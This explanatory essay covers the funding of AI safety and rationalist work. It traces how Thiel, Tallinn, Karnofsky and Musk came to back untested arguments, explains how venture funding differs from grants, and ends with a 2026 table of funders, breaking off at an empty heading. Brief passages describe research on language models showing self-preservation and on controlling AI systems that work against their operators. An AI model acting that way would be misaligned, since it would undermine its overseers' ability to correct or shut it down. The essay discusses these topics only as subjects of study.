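# Who funds AI safety and rationalist ideas about AI, and why they back arguments that cannot yet be tested

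## What is being funded, and by what kinds of money?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. It includes testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon and proving theorems about machines that nobody has built. Since the early 2000s, a small set of technology investors and donors has paid for much of this work. Many of them started before any system existed on which to test the claims behind it, and many encountered those claims through two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists.

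People disagree about what counts as AI safety, and the disagreement is partly about money. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include work on biased algorithms, misinformation and breaches of privacy. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but find that people in the field often talk and act as if AI safety were about catastrophes from future systems.

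*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the resulting split. It sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword into "safety" and "ethics", the usual name for work on fairness and present harms. The two groups were nearly equal in size (2,874 and 2,959, with 609 mixed), but 83 per cent of co-authorship links joined people from the same group. Keywords are a blunt way to sort researchers, though the separation was well beyond what randomly shuffling the labels produced. A standing complaint on the ethics side, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that funding and attention for unlikely disasters come at the expense of people whom AI already harms. The complaint applies most to donors who came to the field through rationalism and effective altruism, because they have mostly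 paid for work on catastrophe.

### The two communities and their claims

The rationalist community grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and LessWrong, the web forum he opened in 2009. Its members study probability and the systematic errors in human judgement, hoping to believe true things and get better at reaching their goals. The interest in AI predates the forum, as Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

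Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving that do the most good. Its name dates from 2011. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, draw on dozens of interviews to describe how members rank causes by the size of the problem, whether money can help solve it, and how few others are working on it. The movement began with charity for the world's poor, and in the early years this ranking led members to mosquito nets and deworming pills, for which they believed they had strong evidence.

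Many people are both rationalists and effective altruists, especially around San Francisco Bay, and the same donors have supported both communities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the two have by now merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", which sustains itself by recruiting members and producing its own research. That may overstate the merger, since a rationalist need not give anything away, and an effective altruist can think the worry about AI overblown and donate only to malaria charities. Although the rationalists supplied much of the argument, the main difference for funding is that effective altruists built organisations to distribute money. The largest of these in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his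 wife, Cari Tuna.

The argument about how a very capable machine would behave took shape years before any machine could write a passable school essay. Its proponents reasoned that intelligence and good intentions are separate, so a machine could be brilliant at pursuing a goal that no sane person would have chosen for it. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro added that rational agents with very different final goals would converge on some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, since a machine can't make paperclips once it has been switched off. Yudkowsky at first hoped to work out in advance how to build a "friendly" AI. He now argues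 that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and that humanity would die out.

Effective altruists largely adopted this and added that, if the future could hold vast numbers of people, spending money to slightly reduce the chance of extinction might do more good than spending it on mosquito nets. This argument rests on longtermism, the view that the welfare of future people should weigh heavily in decisions today. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled the original case for caring about AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Some effective altruists had doubts about this reasoning. One told Taillandier and colleagues that expected values on such a scale were "kind of like magic numbers", and Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most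 to inspire the movement, had reservations about putting extinction risk ahead of poverty.

Outsiders were even less receptive. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that most academics regarded the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Even sympathetic funders took years to be persuaded.

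### How a venture fund works, and how a grant differs

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for equity, a share of ownership that gains or loses value with the company. Most of it passes through funds. Outside investors, typically pension funds, university endowments and rich families, promise a fund a sum at the start and hand it over as the fund's partners request it. The partners choose the companies. Each company sells new shares to the fund in a funding round, and successive rounds are called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. The share price in a round implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. If an investor pays $5 million for a tenth of the shares, the valuation is $50 million.

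The fund makes no profit until somebody else buys those shares. Usually this means that a larger company takes over the start-up, or that the start-up lists on a stock exchange, and a fund normally has about ten years to get there. Many of the companies will return little or nothing. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies, $100 million in all, and nineteen of them bring back $20 million between them. The twentieth sells for $3 billion. Later rounds have thinned the fund's holding from 10 per cent to 6, so it receives $180 million. The fund has doubled its money, and nine tenths of what it got back came from one company. The partners keep a share of the profit, by custom a fifth, which here makes $20 million, and the outside investors take the other $180 million. (Real funds also charge a yearly fee, which this example leaves out.)

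A venture capital partner owes a return to the people whose money she manages, so when she considers a safety company, she has to ask whether it could become enormous within a decade. Even if she cares a great deal about the dangers of AI, the company's ability to reduce them affects her decision only to the extent that customers will pay for it.

A grant is money that a donor gives without taking ownership or expecting repayment. The recipient may owe a report but doesn't have to sell anything. A donor can therefore fund results that everyone can use for free and nobody would buy, such as a published method for catching a deceptive model. Berger defends his foundation's role on these grounds, arguing that philanthropists can pay for public goods before governments are ready to regulate. But because the results are never sold, grant-makers can't use a sale price to judge whether they were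 right.

### Four kinds of money

Grants to research and policy groups are the oldest kind of funding. Smith reports, for example, that in November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems in check even if they are working against the people who run them. Berger, who is not a neutral source, says such infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and he is probably right.

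Other funders have bought equity in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, whose founders gave a safety argument for starting them. The leading example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reasoning that people who worry about the dangers of AI should be among those at the front of its development. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype's technology, led its Series A round that year. Shareholders in such a lab profit when its models sell. Funders can also support a frontier lab with a grant, which gives them no shares. According to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million while it was still a non-profit.

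Buying equity in start-ups that sell safety or security products is closer to ordinary venture investing. In 2025, the venture firm Menlo Ventures led a funding round in Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells tools for looking inside AI models and adjusting how they behave. A company like this earns money if customers want its product, whether or not they worry about an AI catastrophe. A bank that buys protection for its chatbot, for example, is probably thinking about leaks of customer data.

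Some people invest on the bet that a forecast about AI is right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his long 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI could do the work of an AI researcher within a few years. He then started a hedge fund of the same name to invest on that view. Such a fund can buy shares in firms it expects to profit from a boom, such as chip makers, and bet against firms it expects to suffer. None of this pays for safety work. The fund makes money if AI advances faster than the market expects, and at least for a while it would do so even if safety research made no progress.

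Public debate often fails to distinguish the four. This is partly understandable, because the same people are involved in several of them. Tallinn, for example, also provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants. Strictly, though, "venture capital for AI safety" means equity in labs founded with a safety argument and in start-ups that sell safety or security products. That excludes the Redwood grant, because Coefficient Giving holds nothing it could later sell, and a hedge fund's stake in a listed chip maker, because the company is neither young nor private.

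If the danger from AI turned out to be imaginary, much of a grant for work on it would have been wasted, while a shareholder in Anthropic could still get rich. An investment in a lab is therefore much weaker evidence of belief in the risk argument than a grant is.

### What "speculative" means

Here, a claim is speculative if nobody could check it by observation when the donor or investor committed the money. People also use the word as an insult, and in finance for risky bets, but this narrower sense implies nothing about whether the claim was foolish or later proved true. Whether a claim is speculative depends on the date, so one donor may be funding speculation when another who backs work on the same idea ten years later is not.

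Much of AI safety is not speculative in this sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts harms from AI-generated media among the risks with robust evidence. For other risks, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, it says the case rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Omohundro's claim about self-preservation can now be tested. In 2008 it was an argument about idealised rational agents, and a donor who found it persuasive had no machine to try it on. Researchers now put language models into scenarios that make them choose between their own interests and those of humans, and record what they do. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several such tests and adds a new one, which looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected in 2025 that what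 looks like self-preservation may only be a model's response to conflicting instructions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and called self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence leans towards it but has serious limitations. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so one might have expected a higher grade.

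Uuk and colleagues also use the word "speculative", but as a grade for evidence too weak or too mixed to support a conclusion either way. They grade autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep running without human help, as speculative because the two studies they found point in opposite directions. The claim that AI systems can do this is no longer speculative in the sense defined above, because researchers have tested it.

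## How were the first funders persuaded?

### Thiel and DeepMind

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, gave money to the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013) when few people as wealthy had heard of it. His foundation had given $1.6 million by 2018, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. What persuaded him is less clear. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with a strong influence on Thiel's early investments in AI. But Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012 that he had seen no statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's specific views. Karnofsky had watched Thiel speak at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference,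 and suspected that Thiel disagreed with those views. Thiel wanted faster innovation, while the institute expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. He may simply have liked the conference, or ambitious technology in general.

The summit also led Thiel to an investment worth far more than his gifts. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were starting DeepMind, a London company that hoped to build general AI, and they needed money. According to *Book Review*, millicosm's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths even though players count them as equal in value. This interested Thiel enough that he met the founders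 again the next day, and he later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's retelling of a New York Times report.

DeepMind had just started, so Thiel could judge the founders and their idea but not any results. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same history, gives reasons unrelated to safety for his decisions to invest and later to stop. He liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

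Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* used DeepMind's filings to calculate that Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, then held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, or 27 per cent, more than Hassabis held. At the reported price of $600 million, the stake would have brought in about $164 million, some seventy times the initial $2.25 million. The true multiple is lower if the fund invested more in later rounds.

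Thiel later turned against Yudkowsky's circle. *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (McGill, 2025) quotes Hagey's account of Thiel warning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe this stuff". Woodhouse's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* reports that Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat that the people and forces opposed to technological progress are "the Antichrist". Both accounts are second-hand. If Karnofsky read him correctly in 2012, Thiel may have lost patience more than he changed his mind.

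### Tallinn looks for a bug

There is much less doubt that the arguments themselves persuaded Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn has a background in physics, and sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. Popular Science says that in 2007, when he was looking for something to do next, he came across an online essay by Yudkowsky called "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand articles and blog posts. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them and put them in order on his phone, spent most of a year reading them, and then emailed Yudkowsky.

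Jaan Tallinn and Eliezer Yudkowsky talked for four hours at a café near San Francisco airport. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* dates the meeting to March 2009. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000, and by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

Tallinn says in Tallinn and Labenz (2018) that he was convinced by the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the statistician I. J. Good had put forward in 1965. In this argument, a machine that was better than people at designing machines could design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still, until people could no longer switch it off. Tallinn looked for a flaw in the argument as he would look for a bug in software, and when he couldn't find one, he gave the conclusion some probability.

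This is a good way to catch muddled reasoning, and Tallinn says that programming also taught him humility, because programs he is sure about often fail when he runs them. But nobody could test the self-improvement argument in 2009. The AI systems of the time could beat grandmasters at chess or recognise speech, but each could do only one task. Checking the argument's logic could not settle the factual question of whether each round of improvement would make the next one easier or harder, because a valid argument can still start from a false premise.

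Tallinn gave the idea his reputation as well as his money. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price had heard the arguments many times, but wrote in the New York Times that he began to take them seriously because someone with a practical reputation in software did. In 2012 Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, with close to $200,000 from Tallinn. The centre exists partly because Tallinn could not find a flaw in the arguments and Price respected him. Skype's success showed that Tallinn could think clearly about hard technical problems, but it was hardly evidence about superintelligence.

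Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. He missed the first funding round, as he pointed out in a comment under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, although accounts often name him beside Thiel as one of the first backers. His fund joined the Series B and C rounds and ended with about 1 per cent of the company, which would have been worth about $6 million at the reported sale price.

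### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky encountered the same ideas in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell to look for charities whose results donors could check. He found the ideas fascinating but gave no money to support them. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that people were wrong to laugh the subject off, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

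In May 2011 Karnofsky put his doubts to Tallinn by telephone, and they published an edited transcript with the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky said that the institute's work seemed like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn granted the point, but he put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where you try whatever might save you. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. When Tallinn compared safety work to defusing a bomb, Amodei reasonably answered that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that their efforts would set it off. Tallinn thought the danger shifted the burden of proof to anyone who said the institute's work could not be useful, but a donor cannot judge from the size of a danger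 whether a particular group can reduce it.

A year later Karnofsky published his full critique on LessWrong. He had three main objections to the argument and a separate list of complaints about the organisation.

The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness", a way of specifying an AI's goals so that it would change the world for the better. Karnofsky thought that an AI built on such a theory would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof and found it airtight, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that even a small error would be fatal, as the institute itself believed.

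Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best option and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and leaves the decision to the user. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky expected very capable AI to be a tool by default, as nearly all software was, and complained that the institute assumed it would be an agent without arguing for this. Tallinn had replied in their emails that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and then carried that action out. Karnofsky answered that hooking Google Maps up to drive your car was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Tallinn's forecast was better on this point, since companies now sell AI agents that work by running a language model in a loop of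 roughly this kind.

The third objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. It required a sudden jump to a machine far more capable than people, and existing theory would still have to apply to that machine. Karnofsky thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up looking meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

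The organisation had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. It avoided tests that it might fail. In 2009, when its entire budget was $541,080, it lost $118,803 to theft. Some of its supporters told Karnofsky that with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures did too. He concluded that donors would probably do more for its mission by withholding their money.

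The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. In the same post, Karnofsky still called reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

### MetaMed

One test Karnofsky wanted was commercial. If the people at the institute had the insights they claimed, they should be able to make something customers would buy, such as translation software, and they would learn from the market whether they were as good as they thought. Tallinn had disagreed on the telephone, saying this was like requiring the cure for your own fatal disease to have some other use as well. But rationalists did soon start a business in medicine.

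Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, founded MetaMed in August 2012 with $500,000 from Thiel, according to HealthWorks Collective. Tallinn was its chairman. Patients paid for a team to search the medical literature on their own case. The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) reported that the company had the "bold goal" of delivering personal medical breakthroughs. *MetaMed*, a pitch to LessWrong's readers, argued that doctors don't read the journals that hold the evidence, while MetaMed's researchers knew statistics and many had read LessWrong.

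The premise had some basis, because a few scientifically trained patients had found treatments for themselves. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, designed the radiation course that cured his bladder cancer. But people tell these stories because they ended well, so they don't show how often a hired team would find something that a specialist had missed. MetaMed had a staff of about twenty, and Vassar hoped to automate some of the diagnosis and take on more minor complaints within about three years. The service was expensive, and it was doubtful that ordinary patients would ever be able to afford it. The company closed within a few years.

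Most start-ups fail, so MetaMed's failure is only weak evidence against the idea that good general reasoning lets outsiders beat the professionals in a field they have just entered. Tallinn and Thiel relied on something like that idea when they funded a self-taught theorist to work on AI, although that field had fewer professionals to compare him with. MetaMed's failure is not evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Its backers learned within a few years that they had been wrong about the business, but nobody could have told them whether they were wrong about the Singularity Institute.

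### Superintelligence and Musk

In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter that August, writing that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new group that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Musk, who was already an adviser to CSER, took part and as a result gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, with FLI running the grants (CSER, 2015).

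Musk publicly cited expert opinion as his reason for giving. Many AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for AI safety research, and Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This was better support than Thiel or Tallinn had been able to cite. But the letter asked only for work on making AI systems robust and getting them to do what people want, so a researcher could sign it without believing that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

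The grants were similarly broad. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for related work in law, economics, ethics and policy. FLI chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that $1.5 million was for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. A donor who doubted everything in Bostrom's book could still have been happy to fund much of this work.

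### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore *Superintelligence* or to pan it. He was wrong, which mattered because by then he was running what became Open Philanthropy, with Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money to give away. In September 2016 he explained his change of mind more fully than any other early funder has, in a blog post and a much longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

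The change of mind Karnofsky considered most important was about why experts had not endorsed the institute. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject has experts, and that if they were ignoring the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, people who worked in machine learning told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of appearing unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing it. When the book came out, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and many of the book's points were apparently new to people in the field. Reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist, and he now thought that no academic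 field had the relevant expertise.

This was evidence about what AI researchers thought, and it could have contradicted a prediction Karnofsky had made. It removed a reason to believe the institute was wrong, but that is much weaker than a reason to believe it was right. Karnofsky also used the evidence unevenly. He counted Russell's agreement in favour of the argument, but stopped counting most other researchers' indifference against it because he no longer considered them experts. He had, however, set out to learn whether researchers had good objections they weren't voicing, and a few bad objections were informative for that purpose.

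Karnofsky came to rely less on the distinction between tools and agents, partly because of argument and partly because of technical progress. He had guessed that programmers would be able to see how a capable AI reached its conclusions, and that tools would be easier to build than agents. By 2015 the most exciting work in the field was in deep learning, which produces systems whose inner workings are very hard to understand, and in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does and so is well suited to building agents. He didn't abandon the tool idea, but he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. Of everything that persuaded him, this technical progress came closest to evidence about machines, though it still fell short of showing a machine that pursued a dangerous goal.

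Karnofsky does not directly answer his other two objections in the document. The first was that even a supposedly Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. This had always been an argument against the institute's plan rather than against worrying about AI, and someone who accepts it has more reason to fund other safety research. The second, that the whole scenario was too specific, is more awkward to leave unanswered. During 2015 Karnofsky came to think that very powerful AI might arrive sooner than he had supposed. That would make the subject more urgent, but it wouldn't show that theory written in 2012 would apply to such AI.

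Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation, now called MIRI, lost force partly because it had become better run and more focused. He could see that for himself, but on other points he relied on people he had come to know. In January 2014 he discussed extinction risk at length with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (transcript in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). Such conversations persuaded him that the staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford expected to be able to argue for chances of at least 1 or 10 per cent, and were not relying on infinitesimal probabilities. He was especially impressed by the reasoning of Carl Shulman, a researcher he had known since GiveWell's early days. As he grew more positive about effective altruists in general, he also became readier to believe that they had thought their arguments through. By then he was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead,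 who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and he acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part, "though a relatively minor one". He is probably not the best judge of how large that part was, but few funders would have mentioned it.

Finally, Karnofsky relaxed the standard itself. In 2007 he had distrusted any project that couldn't test its ideas and correct them as it went. Since then he had read a good deal of history and found more successes than he expected among foundations and laboratories that had worked towards distant goals with little feedback. Thinkers who reasoned from first principles had also done better than he expected. Jeremy Bentham, for example, favoured equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts when most people found such opinions repugnant. Karnofsky argued that there were too many of these successes to be a lucky few among many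 failures, but he based this on an impression from his reading, not a count. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical, and he called the importance of AI risk "far from a settled case".

By the time he wrote this, Open Philanthropy had joined Musk in funding the FLI grants and had called AI risk an outstanding cause. It later made grants to MIRI itself.

### Nobody to overrule them

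Tallinn, Musk and Karnofsky had all read long texts before they paid for anything, and all the early funders met the people they were funding or investing in. But reading and meetings can't have been enough on their own, because Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's main series of essays by 2012, and had spent years talking to his supporters, without being persuaded. Tallinn was willing to check the argument himself and trust the result. Karnofsky wanted to know what AI researchers thought of it and, judging by his statement, so did Musk.

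None of these funders needed anyone else's permission. Tallinn wrote his first cheque after a single meeting, and Musk announced $10 million in the same month as the conference. Karnofsky took eight years, and the money wasn't his, but Open Philanthropy had deliberately arranged its decisions so that he and a few others had most of the influence. He compared this to a hedge fund or a venture capital firm, where a change in the leaders' worldview can change what the firm buys.

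A public research council would have sent the Singularity Institute's proposals to expert reviewers. If Karnofsky was right in 2016, there were no such experts. The proposals would have gone to computer scientists instead, who would probably have rejected them, some without any particular objection. Private donors allowed the work to start years earlier than it otherwise could have, but nobody could have stopped Thiel, Tallinn or Musk if he had misjudged the argument.

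## How much money is there, and how concentrated is it?

Philanthropists expect to commit about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. Over half of it will come from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. These totals are sums of the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as it stood on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small funder, with a public website where donors choose projects. It compiled the figures from grant databases, job adverts and a few private messages, and warns that many are best guesses.

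### From two institutes to a billion dollars

In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at MIRI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Together they spent about $1.7 million, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. Musk's gift in January 2015 was nearly six times as large. By 2017 the centre estimated that the whole field was spending about $9 million a year.

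Tens of millions of dollars was still a lot of money several years later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $33 million in 2023, most of it for AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists set up in 2017 to make small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024.

Figures for AI safety funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) depend heavily on what they include. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the 2024 total at $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for the same year, but only for technical research. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting the groups and events that bring them into the field. All three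 figures may be right, but combining them in one trend line would show growth or a collapse that never happened.

Coefficient's wider series is the best guide to the recent growth. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion by the end of the year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. For comparison, Fortune (2025) reported that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried had by then given a total of more than $1 billion, according to a count by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who tracks the field's donors.

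Coefficient did not foresee the size of this jump. In the March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would be helping to start organisations that could use more money later. By September, Coefficient had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Its staff had also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Recipients will spend much of this in 2027 or later, so the field's spending is growing more slowly than the commitments.

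The figure of over $1 billion for AI is also hard to reconcile with Coefficient's overall budget. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports Berger's figure of $2 billion for all causes in 2026, about half of it for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion, which is less than the AI figure plus the more than $150 million for biosecurity, even before any grants for farm animals or housing. Berger may have counted payments while his colleagues counted commitments, or he may have used an older forecast.

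### The funders in 2026

Manifund lists thirteen funders. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and a dash means that Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 13.5% |
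| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to rich donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from more than a dozen donors | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | Funded by Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant round with several donors | 0 | 45 | 2.4% |
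| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | 15 | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that now makes grants | 0 | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Funded by the German investor Jan Beckers | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Public grant-making platform | 6 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2% |
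| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** | **100%** |

Coefficient's share is its own figure divided by the total:

- 2025: 409 ÷ 566 = 72 per cent
- 2026: 1,000 ÷ 1,852 = 54 per cent

The three largest funders are expected to provide 78 per cent of the money in 2026, and the eight smallest 11 per cent. On these figures, the field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient, even though Coefficient is giving far more than before.

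Some grantees already draw on several of these sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a research group in Berkeley, names five principal supporters for 2025, including Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences. It does not break down the $30 million by funder, so Coefficient may still have supplied most of it.

### How reliable are the shares?

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient has given BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invites proposals for a programme of about $10 million that Astralis runs with Macroscopic, and both funders may be counting that money. But removing all of BlueDot's row, the $2.8 million and the $10 million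 would lower the total by only $24 million and raise Coefficient's share by less than a percentage point.

The table also understates how widely Moskovitz gives. SFF's total nearly doubled in 2026, largely because of his money. Tallinn put $34.1 million into its main round, about what the whole fund gave in 2025, and Moskovitz supplied the other $29 million. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both of Moskovitz's sums to Coefficient's billion raises the share to 56 per cent.

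However, not all of Coefficient's money is his. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation he set up with Tuna. If other donors also supplied a fifth of its AI grants in 2026, the couple's share of funding for the whole field would be about 45 per cent. I know of no published split for AI alone, so their share could easily be higher or lower.

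Promised money affects the total much more than double counting does. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's $250 million is an estimate of what it might reach by the end of the year. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic says it will give "up to" $100 million, including money for other causes such as animal welfare. Astralis had raised a little over $60 million by August.

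If the OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million and Astralis only $60 million, while Longview and Macroscopic give the same as in 2025, the total falls to $1,482 million and Coefficient's share is 67 per cent rather than 54. Most of the apparent fall in concentration since 2025 therefore depends on these four funders giving what they have said they hope to give.

Coefficient's row is uncertain as well. For 2025, Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million would reduce its 2025 share to 69 per cent. For 2026, the same two lists showed only $287 million in the autumn, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. They omitted the $160 million for Resolution and the new money for Redwood. Outsiders can't yet confirm most of the billion from published grants, though Coefficient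 has little obvious reason to exaggerate it.

### Governments, labs and investors

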